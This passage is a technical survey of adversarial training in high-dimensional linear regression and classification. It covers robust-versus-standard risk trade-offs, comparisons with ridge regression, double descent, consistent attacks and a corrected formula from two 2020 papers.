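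With two examples per parameter, adversarial training lowers the standard risk from 2.00 to 1.42, but with ten it raises the risk from 1.11 to 1.25. The difference gap(n), defined in the first section, is therefore negative in small samples, then turns positive and approaches 0.23 as n grows. In the staircase example, by contrast, robust training did harm only in small samples.

Shrinking an estimated vector reduces the fitted noise in it, but also shrinks the true signal, which introduces a systematic error. When data are scarce, the estimate contains a lot of noise and the noise reduction is the larger effect. When data are plentiful, the estimate contains little noise to remove, but a fixed ε still shrinks the signal.

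Javanmard and colleagues also calculated what a very small ε does when n is larger than p. For σ = V = 1, the standard risk initially falls at a rate of about

1.6 × (n/p) / (n/p − 1)² per unit of ε

The rate is 3.2 with two examples per parameter and 0.2 with ten. It stays above zero at every finite n/p, so weak enough adversarial training always improves on least squares. But the useful range of ε narrows as n/p grows. With ten examples per parameter, the standard risk starts to rise at about ε = 0.15.

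Tsipras and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern in neural networks, where adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training examples were few. The linear model shows that regularisation alone can produce such a benefit.

### Ridge regression gives the same benefit

Least squares is a weak baseline when data are scarce, because hardly anyone would then use it without regularisation. Ridge regression, the usual choice, adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the sum of squared errors. In this model, λ = pσ²/V² minimises the standard risk, and the last column of the table uses this value.

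No choice of ε in adversarial training can achieve a lower standard risk than tuned ridge regression. If every coordinate of θ* were drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance V², the tuned ridge estimate would be the mean of θ* given the data, which has the lowest average squared error of any estimator. Adversarial training with a Euclidean ball treats all directions alike, so its risk depends on θ* only through its length. In high dimensions, all vectors drawn this way have almost the same length, so the comparison of averages also holds for any fixed θ* of that length.

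Adversarial training can nearly match the standard risk of tuned ridge regression, but its risk is never lower. At n/p = 2 it is within 0.01 of the ridge value, and at n/p = 10 with ε = 0.15 it is again about 1.10. Whether robust training appears to help or harm small-sample accuracy therefore depends on how well the standard model is regularised.

When data are scarce (n/p = 2 and below), the ridge model in the table has a lower robust risk than the adversarially trained one, even though nobody tuned it for robustness. Always predicting zero also does better than adversarial training in these rows, with a robust risk of 2.00. Adversarial training minimises the robust risk on its training examples, which in small samples is a poor estimate of the robust risk on new ones. At n/p = 10, adversarial training has the lower robust risk, at 1.84 compared with 2.12 for ridge regression.

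Squaring out the training loss shows how the methods are related:

(|y − xᵀθ| + ε‖θ‖)² = (y − xᵀθ)² + 2ε‖θ‖ × |y − xᵀθ| + ε²‖θ‖²

The first and last terms are ridge regression. The middle term shrinks the coefficients more when the model fits badly, but it also penalizes even small training errors. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared adversarial training with ridge regression on medical data from 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables. The coefficients shrank in very similar ways as the ridge penalty or the adversary's radius grew. But a large enough radius made every adversarially trained coefficient exactly zero, whereas ridge coefficients only approach zero.

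Adversarial training also differs from ridge regression when there are more parameters than examples. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that it then returns the minimum-norm interpolant for every radius up to some threshold, so below the threshold it has no effect. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) points out that ridge regression approaches the interpolant only as its penalty goes to zero. Reducing the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant introduces errors, and the middle term of the adversarial loss penalizes them in proportion to their size. Ridge regression penalizes only their squares, which are tiny when the errors are small, so some shrinking always lowers its loss.

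This explains why adversarial training has a weak effect in the first row of the table. At n/p = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the adversarially trained model still fits about 87% of its examples exactly and is little better than the interpolant. Ridge regression reduces the standard risk by 0.72 here, compared with 0.10 for adversarial training.

### Double descent and its moving peak

The number of parameters per example, p/n, increases from the bottom of the table to the top. The standard risk of least squares rises from 1.11 at p/n = 0.1 to infinity at p/n = 1, then falls to 2.50 at p/n = 2 and approaches 2 for still larger models. This pattern is called double descent because in many models the risk also falls before the rise. That first fall occurs because a larger model can represent the truth better. In this linear model every version contains the true predictor, so the risk is lowest when p is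 small compared with n.

The peak lies at p = n because the model then has just enough parameters to fit its data exactly. Only one exact fit exists, and it generally needs very large weights to reproduce the noise. With more parameters, many exact fits exist, and the one with the minimum norm can have smaller weights.

Adversarial training penalises large weights, so it removes the infinite peak. Javanmard and colleagues found that a lower peak remains and moves towards larger models as ε increases. In the example with ε = 0.5, the standard risk is 1.88 at p = n, rises to 2.40 at p = 2n, and then falls towards 2.

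The threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues found helps explain the shift. In their simulations with 60 examples, the threshold rose with the number of features. If ε stays fixed as p grows, the threshold is still below ε just above p = n, and adversarial training avoids the exact fit and its large weights. In much larger models the threshold exceeds ε, and training returns the interpolant, whose risk is falling by then. The peak lies in between, and with a larger ε the return to interpolation happens at a larger p.

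Adding a parameter to a linear model also adds an input variable, so these curves compare models of different sizes on different prediction problems. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separate model size from the number of inputs by using random features regression. Their model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the N weights of the second layer. The number of inputs d can then stay the same while N grows. The true output is still a linear function of the inputs plus noise.

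Without an adversary, the largest random features models had the lowest risk in the main example, unlike in the linear model. With an adversary, large size was often a disadvantage. With three examples per input, a true vector of length 1, no label noise and ε up to 0.5, the robust risk was lowest at a finite number of features, somewhat above the number of examples, and rose again beyond that number. As ε grew, the peak moved to the right of N = n, as in the linear model.

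For ε of 1 or more, the adversarially trained model had a higher robust risk than a model that always predicts zero, at every model size Hassani and Javanmard considered. The linear example above shows the same failure at n/p = 2 with a weaker adversary. Their results show that the poor robustness of large models in the linear analysis is not merely a result of adding inputs. They do not show how much standard accuracy a larger network loses, because Hassani and Javanmard analysed robust risk.

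### Other norms and unequal variances

In *Robust Linear Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon allow any population covariance Σ and any norm for measuring the size of an attack. The formula for R keeps its form, except that the dual norm of θ replaces the Euclidean length. The dual norm is the most that an attack of size 1 can change the prediction. If the adversary may change every coordinate by up to r, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

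Up to a constant factor, the most robust predictor minimises

(θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + r² × (dual norm of θ)²

For Euclidean attacks this is ridge regression applied to the true vector, with penalty r². In a direction where the inputs have variance v, it multiplies the true weight by v/(v + r²), so the shrinkage is no longer uniform as it was in the isotropic case. Directions with high variance keep most of their weight, while those with low variance lose most of it because an attack of size r is large compared with the natural variation there.

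Whether accuracy and robustness conflict then depends on how the true weights are distributed across directions of high and low variance. Dohmatob and Scetbon let the k-th largest variance fall as a power of k, faster than 1/k, and the k-th squared weight fall as k^(−a). If a is above 1, the true weight vector has bounded length even in infinitely many dimensions, and its robust risk is within a constant factor of the best possible. If a is 1 or less, its length grows without limit as the dimension increases, and accurate predictors can be far from robust even though a less accurate predictor is robust to the same small attacks.

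An analysis that is accurate only to within a constant factor would not detect an improvement as small as the one in the isotropic example, where robust training lowers the robust risk from 2.05 to 1.76. The result for a > 1 therefore rules out a severe conflict but not a moderate one like that in the table.

The analysis concerns the population and does not depend on how a model was trained, so any conflict it shows is persistent. In simulations, Dohmatob and Scetbon fitted least squares to growing samples and measured the fitted model's robust risk. As n increased, this risk approached that of the true vector, which was far above the optimum when a was 1 or less. In that case, more data led standard training to an accurate predictor with poor robustness.

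The choice of norm also affects which training methods work. A companion paper by the same two researchers, also called *Robust Linear Regression*, studies gradient descent stopped before it converges. Early stopping keeps the weights small, and the paper shows that it is optimal up to a constant against Euclidean attacks. If the adversary can move further in some directions than in others, early stopping can be arbitrarily far from optimal. The paper proposes another estimator whose robust risk, given the full distribution, is within a factor of 1.1124 of the best for any norm.

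### Training by stochastic gradient descent

Javanmard and colleagues' theorem describes the exact minimiser of the training loss. Many models are instead trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small batch. Sabelli analysed a version that uses each example once, with inputs of any covariance, and derived equations that predict both risks throughout training when the dimension is large.

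For least squares, adversarial training in this form behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a ridge penalty. The learning rate and the penalty both change during training, depending on the ratio of the current weight vector's length to the size of its typical error. If this ratio stabilizes, the weights converge to the ridge solution for the penalty reached by then.

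The learning rate also affects the outcome. For standard least squares without noise, a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the optimum. Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this for the adversarial version. A learner with a fixed learning rate can therefore miss the Pareto frontier even with unlimited examples, whereas the exact minimiser would reach it.

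## High-dimensional linear classification: small samples can reverse the effect of robust training

In the regression model, robust training shortened the weight vector, which reduced accuracy even with unlimited data. A linear classifier predicts the sign of xᵀθ, which stays the same when θ gets shorter, so robust training can change the classifier's accuracy only by changing the direction of θ. Whether this change improves or reduces accuracy depends on the shape of the perturbation set and the number of training examples per dimension.

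### Two overlapping Gaussian classes

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, studied the two Gaussian classes of Schmidt's model, with means μ and −μ and variance 1 in each of d coordinates. Here the length V of μ stays fixed as d grows, so the classes always overlap. The most accurate classifier has weights μ and accuracy Φ(V), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. All the examples below use V = 1, which gives an accuracy of 84.1%.

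As in the section on robust self-training, the robust accuracy of a classifier with weights θ is

Φ( (μᵀθ − ε × dual norm of θ) / ‖θ‖ )

and setting ε to zero gives its standard accuracy. The dual norm is the length of θ for a Euclidean attack and the sum of the absolute weights for an adversary who may change every coordinate by up to ε (an ℓ∞ attack). If the adversary has a total budget ε to divide among the coordinates (an ℓ1 attack), it is the largest absolute weight.

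Adversarial training minimises the average of a convex, decreasing loss, such as log(1 + e^(−t)), at

t = yᵢxᵢᵀθ − ε × dual norm of θ

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi let n and d grow at a fixed sampling ratio n/d and used the same minimax theorem as in regression to express both accuracies in terms of a few numbers. In simulations with 400 dimensions, gradient descent matched the predicted curves almost perfectly.

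### Separable data and the maximum margin

The results depend on whether the training data are robustly separable, which means that some θ makes t positive for every training example. Such a classifier labels the whole training set correctly even under attack. In high dimensions the change is abrupt: below a threshold value of n/d the data are almost certainly separable, and above it they almost certainly are not. For a Euclidean attack, the threshold is

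1 / ( min over s of E[ (ε√(1 + s²) − Vs + g√(1 + s²))₊² ] )

where g is a standard Gaussian variable and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. Without an adversary, the formula gives about 3.7 examples per dimension. With ε = 0.5 it gives about 1.5, because a classifier has to keep every example further from its boundary. Even if μ is zero and the inputs carry no information about the labels, the data are separable up to n/d = 2.

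On separable data, making θ longer drives the loss towards zero, so the loss has no finite minimiser. The direction of θ still settles down. Gradient descent converges to the direction of the shortest θ that satisfies

yᵢxᵢᵀθ − ε × dual norm of θ ≥ 1 for every training example

With ε = 0 this is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points.

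For a Euclidean attack, the direction of θ does not depend on ε. Let θ = cu, where u has length 1, and let m(u) be the smallest value of yᵢxᵢᵀu in the training set. The constraints become c(m(u) − ε) ≥ 1, so the u that maximizes m(u) allows the smallest c, whatever the value of ε. Adversarial training therefore returns the same classifier as standard training, with the same standard accuracy and robustness.

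Once ε exceeds the largest margin, the data are no longer robustly separable, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that standard accuracy then rises with ε. The solution at large ε helps explain this rise. The best weight vector θ is zero when ε is large enough, and it is very short when ε is just below that threshold. The loss is almost linear for small t, so this short θ points along the average of yᵢxᵢ. The average uses every example equally, whereas the maximum-margin classifier depends mainly on the examples nearest the boundary and fits more of their noise. The following values come from the limiting formulas.

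| n/d | Data separable up to ε = | Standard accuracy while separable | Standard accuracy near the largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 70.2% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 71.8% | 79.3% |

Ordinary regularisation can again supply this benefit, since standard training with a heavy ridge penalty also approaches the average of yᵢxᵢ. As n/d goes to infinity, standard and robust training both approach μ and the benefit disappears. Robust training against a Euclidean attack on these classes therefore does not reduce standard accuracy at any sample size.

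### Attacks on every coordinate

The results differ for ℓ∞ attacks. In Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's experiments, the entries of μ were random with typical size 1/√d, and ε was a multiple of 1/√d. As ε increased, standard accuracy fell, then rose, then fell again. The first fall happened while the data were separable, and accuracy began to rise when they no longer were. The value of ε at which accuracy began to fall again changed with n/d. At n/d = 0.5, the data stayed separable over the whole range of ε, so accuracy only fell. ℓ1 attacks produced a similar pattern.

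Accuracy falls at first because, as ε approaches the limit of separability, the constraints leave only the classifier with the largest margin relative to the sum of absolute weights, and such classifiers tend to have many zero weights. Every coordinate carries some information here, so zero weights discard some of it, whereas they would suit a μ with few nonzero entries. Past the limit, training can no longer satisfy every constraint and starts to average over examples, which reduces noise as in the Euclidean case. For very large ε, however, only the coordinate with the largest average of yᵢxᵢ keeps any weight, and accuracy collapses.

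Robust accuracy fell almost linearly with ε on separable data. Part of this drop was unavoidable because the test-time attack grew along with the training attack. For both Euclidean and ℓ∞ attacks, standard accuracy always improved with more examples per dimension, so the double descent seen in regression did not appear.

### Which costs survive unlimited data

With unlimited data, t is a Gaussian variable with mean μᵀθ minus ε times the dual norm, and standard deviation ‖θ‖. Among weight vectors of equal length, the one with the highest mean has both the lowest expected loss and the highest robust accuracy. Adversarial training therefore finds the most robust linear classifier. Any persistent trade-off comes from a difference between that classifier and the most accurate one.

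Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi credit Dobriban and colleagues with deriving the most robust linear classifiers for known class means. For a Euclidean attack, the penalty is the same for all weight vectors of equal length, so μ is optimal for both accuracy and robustness. For an ℓ∞ attack, the most robust weights are obtained by moving every entry of μ towards zero by ε and setting entries smaller than ε in absolute value to zero. This leaves the direction of μ unchanged only if all its nonzero entries have the same absolute value. In the earlier illustration of Schmidt's model, every entry was 1, so μ was both accurate and robust.

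When the entries of μ vary like draws from a Gaussian, the two classifiers differ. Each cell below gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy, both with unlimited data.

| ε × √d | Most accurate classifier | Most robust classifier | Coordinates the robust classifier ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.1% / 72.6% | 83.0% / 74.1% | 38% |
| 1 | 84.1% / 58.0% | 79.3% / 65.1% | 68% |

An ℓ∞ attack therefore causes a persistent loss of 1.2 points in the first row and 4.8 points in the second. The additional loss on separable data is a finite-sample effect, because the data stop being separable as n/d grows.

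Robustness to Euclidean attacks can also reduce accuracy, however large the sample, if the input variances are unequal. The most accurate weights are Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ now denotes the covariance within each class. The most robust weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with ε. Adding τ to every variance affects the weights most in the directions with little noise.

Robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited training data. In one example with two features, the first has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 in class +1, and the second has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The most accurate classifier weights them 8 to 1, because the first is more reliable. An adversary with ε of about 0.89 can cancel most of the first feature's signal, so the most robust classifier weights the two features 2 to 1. This raises robust accuracy from 73.4% to 81.4%, but it also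 raises standard error from 1.3% to 3.7%.

The October 2026 paper *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* proves that the same loss occurs in a model that learns from examples in its input. The model is a linear transformer, a simplified version of the network behind language models. It trains on many classification tasks, each a random rotation of the same pair of Gaussian classes. For a new task, it reads labelled, unperturbed examples and then, without changing its weights, classifies a further input that a Euclidean adversary may have altered.

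The theorem covers unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples per task. Let r be the number of different variances among the directions in which the class means differ. If r = 1, adversarial training does not reduce standard accuracy. If r is 2 or more, it reduces standard accuracy by a fixed positive amount for every permitted ε > 0, even with unlimited data. The proof requires ε < ‖μ‖ and at least r layers. With that many layers, the transformer can represent the best classifier, so a shortage of layers does not explain the loss.

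Finite data adds a further error. The adversarially trained transformer's robust error exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of training tasks and N is the number of examples per task. More data removes this excess but not the loss of standard accuracy.

Adversarial training also lowered the standard accuracy of conventional six-layer transformers in experiments on pairs of unseen image classes. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, standard accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%, while robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, another image collection, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, which is within the variation between runs. These experiments used finite data, so they do not establish how much of the drop would persist with unlimited data.

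### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

In the examples so far, robust training tends to help against attacks when data are plentiful. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, show that with few examples it can make a classifier worse even against the attack used in training. These attacks are directed, meaning that they use the allowed perturbation to remove information about the true class.

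The model has one informative coordinate, equal to r/2 in class +1 and −r/2 in class −1, so r is now the distance between the classes. The other d − 1 coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The adversary may shift only the informative coordinate, by up to ε < r/2. The shift never changes the coordinate's sign, so the perturbation is consistent, and a classifier that uses only this coordinate has zero standard error and zero robust error.

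The learner returns the robust maximum-margin classifier. When n is smaller than d − 1, the noise coordinates alone can separate the training set, with some margin γ. Suppose that the classifier has weight a on the informative coordinate and a weight vector of length b on the noise, with a² + b² = 1. Its margin on the attacked training set is at most

a(r/2 − ε) + bγ

which is largest when a and b are in the ratio r/2 − ε to γ. Training on the attack makes the informative coordinate look weaker without touching the noise, so the classifier moves weight from the signal to the noise. This makes its predictions harder for the adversary to change, but also less accurate to begin with.

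Call the size of the attack in training ε_train and its size at test time ε_test. The robust error is

Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / γ )

Setting ε_test to zero gives the standard error. The formula yields the main theorem of Clarysse and colleagues, which states that when n < d − 1, the robust error for any ε_test < r/2 strictly increases with ε_train for almost every training set. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the increase, using the fact that γ typically differs from √((d − 1)/n) by at most a little more than 1, so the margin available from the noise is larger when there are fewer examples.

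The next table applies the formula to d = 10,000 and r = 12, with the typical γ for each sample size. The attack at test time has ε = 4, and adversarial training uses the same ε. Each cell gives the standard error, then the robust error.

| Training examples | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% / 19.8% | 19.8% / 38.8% |
| 200 | 0.0% / 4.3% | 4.3% / 28.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% / below 0.01% | below 0.01% / 9.1% |
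| 5,000 | 0.0% / below 0.01% | 0.0% / below 0.01% |

The standard error after adversarial training equals the robust error after standard training in every row, because the formula is symmetric. Adversarial training therefore reduces accuracy exactly as much as the attack reduces the accuracy of a classifier with standard training. When the adversarially trained classifier is attacked at test time, it incurs both losses.

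Robust training increases robust error most at an intermediate sample size, here by 24 points with 200 examples. With fewer examples, the increase is smaller because standard training also fails to learn the signal. Clarysse and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in simulations.

The trade-off in standard accuracy and the accompanying loss of robust accuracy both disappear with enough data. Above about two examples per dimension, the noise coordinates can no longer separate the training set, according to Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's threshold formula with μ = 0. Any weight on the noise then reduces the margin, so standard and robust training both return the correct classifier.

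The adversary in the model needs to know which coordinate carries the signal, but Clarysse and colleagues extend the theorem to small ℓ1 attacks, which can alter any coordinate. The best such attack spends its whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, and their proof requires the signal to be strong enough that this coordinate is the one carrying it. The theorem does not cover Euclidean and ℓ∞ attacks, because they spread their budget over many coordinates.

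### Small image sets with masks and poor lighting

To test the effect on photographs, Clarysse and colleagues drew subsets of CIFAR-10 with equal numbers of images per class. The adversary could black out any square of 2 × 2 pixels, which hides part of the object but leaves it recognisable to a person. At test time they tried every mask position. This would have taken too long during training, so they used the gradient of the loss to pick four promising positions and trained on the worst of them.

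With 500 training images, adversarial training increased both errors for all four networks in their comparison:

| Network | Standard training: standard / robust error | Adversarial training: standard / robust error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% / 64% | 52% / 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45% / 62% | 53% / 68% |
| VGG11 | 40% / 55% | 48% / 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% / 60% | 50% / 65% |

Adversarial training made the predictions more stable. The share of test images on which some mask could change the prediction fell for every network, for example from 43% to 34% for VGG11. But the standard error rose by 8 or 9 points, which outweighed this gain and raised the robust error. With larger subsets, adversarial training instead lowered the robust error of a ResNet18.

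Searching more candidate positions for the worst mask during training made predictions more stable but increased both standard and robust error. In this small-sample setting, training on a weaker attack therefore worked better, contrary to the usual advice to train on the strongest available attack.

The size of the effect on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because repeated runs at a given sample size used the same subset of images and differed only in the randomness of training. The 2-point increase for ResNet34, for example, could depend on which 500 images the researchers drew. Similar results on other data make it less likely that the overall pattern is due to chance. One experiment used photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds, and the adversary could brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training raised the robust error with fewer than about 200 images and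 lowered it with more. Adversarial training against motion blur on the bird also raised the robust error with 20 images.

These experiments do not contradict the gains in robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-10. That work used the full training set and an attack that changes every pixel slightly without hiding the object.

### Perfect fits can harm robustness without label noise

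The learner in the theorem separates its training data perfectly, so the harm might come from fitting the data too closely. Clarysse and colleagues tried early stopping on 20 bird photographs with the lighting attack, halting each method when its robust error on held-out data was lowest. This narrowed the difference between the methods, but adversarial training still had a higher robust error (33.5%) than standard training (29.1%).

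A perfect fit can be harmful even when every training label is correct, as in the earlier noiseless experiments from *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021). Noiseless linear regression shows why. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the true vector θ* has length 1, and there are half as many examples as dimensions. The minimum-norm interpolant is the projection of θ* onto the directions that the training inputs span. In high dimensions, it has a standard risk of 0.5 and a component of length 0.5 at right angles to θ*, which contributes nothing to the true output.

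An adversary who moves inputs only at right angles to θ* never changes the correct output, but can exploit the component of the interpolant's weights at right angles to θ*. With ε = 0.5, the interpolant's robust risk is about 0.84. Multiplying all its weights by 0.8 means it no longer fits the training data perfectly and raises the standard risk slightly, to 0.52, but lowers the robust risk to 0.79. Some shrinkage always lowers the robust risk here, for the same reason as in the Gaussian regression model with noisy labels.

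With as many examples as dimensions, the interpolant equals θ* and has no component at right angles to it, so the harm from interpolation here is a finite-sample effect. In classification, shrinking all weights by the same factor would not change the predictions, so regularisation has to work by changing the direction of the weight vector.

### Attacks that cannot change the correct label

Restricting adversaries in this way also makes it possible to separate the part of a classifier's robust error that more data can remove from the part that it cannot. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, assume that the true label depends on xᵀw*, for some unknown vector w*, and allow only perturbations that leave xᵀw* unchanged. This is stricter than keeping the label the same, since an input far from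 the true boundary could move towards it without crossing. Their consistent robust error is therefore a lower bound on the error from all label-preserving attacks.

For Euclidean attacks and noiseless labels, a consistent attack of size ε does exactly as much damage as an unrestricted attack of size ε sin θ, where θ is the angle between the learned weights and w*. This is because the adversary can use only the component of the learned weight vector that is perpendicular to w*.

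For example, suppose the inputs are Gaussian with length about 1, and let ε = 1/√d. With 10,000 dimensions, the attack then moves an input by 1% of its length. The table gives the share of inputs whose predicted label each adversary can change.

| Cosine of the angle between learned and true weights | Consistent attack | Unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 68% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 68% |
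| 1 | 0% | 68% |

Learning the correct direction removes all vulnerability to consistent attacks. It does not reduce vulnerability to unrestricted attacks, because they can still push inputs across the true boundary, where the original label is no longer correct.

Vilucchio and colleagues derived the consistent errors of trained classifiers as n and d grow together, building on formulas for the unrestricted robust error from Tanner and colleagues. Both errors fell as n/d increased, and the consistent error fell faster, but some vulnerability to consistent attacks remained at any fixed n/d. If the entries of w* vary continuously, even the best possible estimator has a standard error that shrinks only in proportion to d/n. For some sparse or discrete w*, exact recovery is possible above a critical ratio, much as in the model of Clarysse and colleagues.

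Regularisation can reduce the vulnerability at a given sample size. The analysis supports penalising the dual norm of the weights, as adversarial training does, but a penalty that suits the attack may not suit w*, as the ℓ∞ example showed.

The effect of adding parameters depends on the error measure. Vilucchio and colleagues also analysed a model in which the learner sees p features derived from d hidden variables. When p becomes very large relative to n, the consistent robust error rises with p, but the attack changes a smaller share of inputs from correctly classified to misclassified. The consistent robust error is the sum of this share and the standard error, so the standard error must be rising. The share falls because the classifier gets fewer inputs right before the attack.

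## Two Gaussian classes: when more data widen or narrow the gap

The results on linear classification held the number of examples per dimension fixed. Two papers instead keep the problem fixed and add examples. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) concludes that extra data can widen the gap between robust and standard training before narrowing it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) concludes that extra data can make the robust model less accurate. The first conclusion is correct, but the second relies on a wrong formula. With the correct formula, the robust model improves steadily as data are added whenever the attack is weaker than the signal.

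### A loss that treats each coordinate separately

Both papers use two equally likely Gaussian classes, as in Schmidt's model, and an adversary who may change every coordinate by up to ε. Each coordinate of the input is independent, with mean yμ and standard deviation σ, where μ ≥ 0 and both values may differ between coordinates. The classifier is linear, each of its weights must lie between −W and W, and its loss is

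ℓ = −y × xᵀw

This loss is negative for a correct prediction and decreases as the input moves farther from the boundary on the correct side. Without the limit W, a learner could lower the loss without bound by scaling up w.

Let u be the average of yx over the training set in one coordinate. The best attack shifts that coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, so robust training chooses each weight separately to maximise

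wu − ε|w|, with |w| ≤ W

Standard training is the case ε = 0, where the solution is W if u is positive and −W if u is negative. On fresh unperturbed data, a weight w contributes −μw to the expected loss.

In one dimension, the linear loss is closely related to the error rate, because all positive weights classify inputs identically. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and W = 1, an expected loss of −1 corresponds to 69.1% standard accuracy, and an expected loss of 0 corresponds to 50% if a zero weight means guessing. Accuracy varies linearly between these values. With several coordinates, there is no such simple conversion.

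### The claimed regimes

Chen and colleagues prove that when ε is smaller than every positive μ, the gap first grows with n and later shrinks. If all coordinates have the same μ and σ, it grows at least until n reaches

(σ/μ)² × max{ 3/2, 2 log(1/(1 − ε/μ)) }

and it shrinks once n exceeds a similar expression with a larger constant. When ε is greater than μ, the gap grows at every sample size and approaches a positive limit.

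Min and colleagues describe the robust model's own standard loss in three regimes:

- Against a weak adversary, the loss falls with every additional example.
- Against a medium adversary, with ε below μ but close to it, the loss falls, rises and falls again. This is double descent in the sample size, as opposed to the double descent in model size seen in regression. The rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ.
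- Against a strong adversary, with ε at least μ, the loss rises once n is large enough.

In the 2021 conference version, Min and colleagues explain the medium regime by two opposing effects. With more data, the learner can estimate the distribution more accurately, but the adversary also has more examples to corrupt.

### The missing zero

The proof of all three regimes starts from a closed form for the robust weight, which Min and colleagues take from a lemma of Chen and colleagues:

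w = W × sign(u − ε × sign(u))

The printed formula correctly gives W times the sign of u when |u| is greater than ε, but wrongly gives −W times the sign of u when |u| is smaller than ε. For example, when u = 0.5, ε = 0.9 and W = 1, it gives w = −1, which is the worst permitted weight. The value of wu − ε|w| is then −1.4, compared with −0.4 for w = 1 and 0 for w = 0.

The correct solution is

w = W × sign(u) if |u| > ε, and w = 0 if |u| < ε

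because any nonzero weight then costs more under attack than it gains. In the August 2020 revision of *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, the proof of the lemma considers only nonzero weights and so misses this solution. The published conference version of that paper has the same limits for the gap, which follow from the faulty formula. The main text of the 2021 version by Min and colleagues still contains the double-descent theorem, without a correction.

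The error affects the two papers differently. Standard and robust training give different solutions only when |u| < ε. In that case, standard training gives W × sign(u) and the true robust solution is 0, but the printed formula gives −W × sign(u), which is twice as far from the standard solution. The correct gap is therefore half the printed one at every sample size. Halving the gap does not change where it widens or narrows, so the theorem of Chen and colleagues still holds, with smaller limits.

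The result for the robust model's loss does not hold in the same way, because the printed loss equals twice the true robust loss minus the standard loss. As the standard loss falls, less is subtracted and the printed loss goes up, which creates the rise in the middle of the double-descent curve.

### A worked example with a weak attack

The table uses one coordinate with μ = 1, σ = 2, ε = 0.9 and W = 1. The values of μ and σ are those used in the simulations of Min and colleagues. All losses are expected values on unperturbed inputs, and the gap is the difference between the unrounded losses.

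| Training examples | Standard training | Robust training, exact | Gap | Robust training, printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.35 | 0.03 | −0.31 |
| 4 | −0.68 | −0.51 | 0.17 | −0.34 |
| 16 | −0.95 | −0.58 | 0.38 | −0.20 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.69 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| 400 | −1.00 | −0.84 | 0.16 | −0.68 |

The last column shows double descent, while the exact loss falls all the way down. This holds for every ε up to μ. The sample average u is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ²/n, so the exact robust loss is

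−μW × [ Φ((μ − ε)√n/σ) − Φ(−(μ + ε)√n/σ) ]

with Φ as in the previous section. As n grows, the first term in the brackets never falls and the second always shrinks, so the loss can only fall. The plots of Min and colleagues do show double descent for ε near 1. Exact training would not produce it, so the plots presumably used the printed formula.

The gap widens at first because standard training needs fewer examples than robust training. Determining whether μ is positive, which is enough for standard training, takes a multiple of (σ/μ)² examples, while robust training requires determining whether μ exceeds ε, which takes a multiple of (σ/(μ − ε))². These quantities are 4 and 400 here. Both models improve as examples are added, but the standard one improves faster at first. The gap peaks at about 0.39, equivalent to 7.4 percentage points of accuracy, with 24 examples, and then closes as the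 robust model catches up.

With unlimited data, u converges to μ, which is greater than ε, so both methods choose w = W and the trade-off arises only from finite samples. But the number of examples needed to bring the gap below 0.01 rises steeply with ε, from about 90 at ε = 0.5 to 2,200 at ε = 0.9 and 220,000 at ε = 0.99. The widening stage lengthens much more slowly, and the gap peaks at about 42 examples when ε = 0.99.

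Despite this delay, robust training does not always improve robustness. Suppose the test-time adversary also has ε = 0.9. With four examples, the expected loss under attack is 0.22 after standard training and almost 0 after robust training. With 100 examples, it is −0.10 after standard training and −0.07 after robust training, so the robustly trained model is worse under attack as well as without one. Robust training still often sets the weight to zero, although a positive weight would give a slightly lower loss even under attack. Clarysse and colleagues proved a similar reversal for attacks aimed at the informative coordinate.

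### When the attack exceeds the signal

If ε is greater than μ, the true robust solution converges to zero, because the attack increases the loss of a correct positive weight by more than the weight reduces it. The robust model's standard loss then rises towards 0, the loss of a classifier that ignores the input. The printed formula instead converges to −W, which would mean that adversarial training learns to predict the wrong class.

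Before this rise there is a short improvement. The exact loss falls until n is about

σ² × log((ε + μ)/(ε − μ)) / (2εμ)

and increases from then on. With ε = 1.2 and the other values unchanged, the turning point is at four examples:

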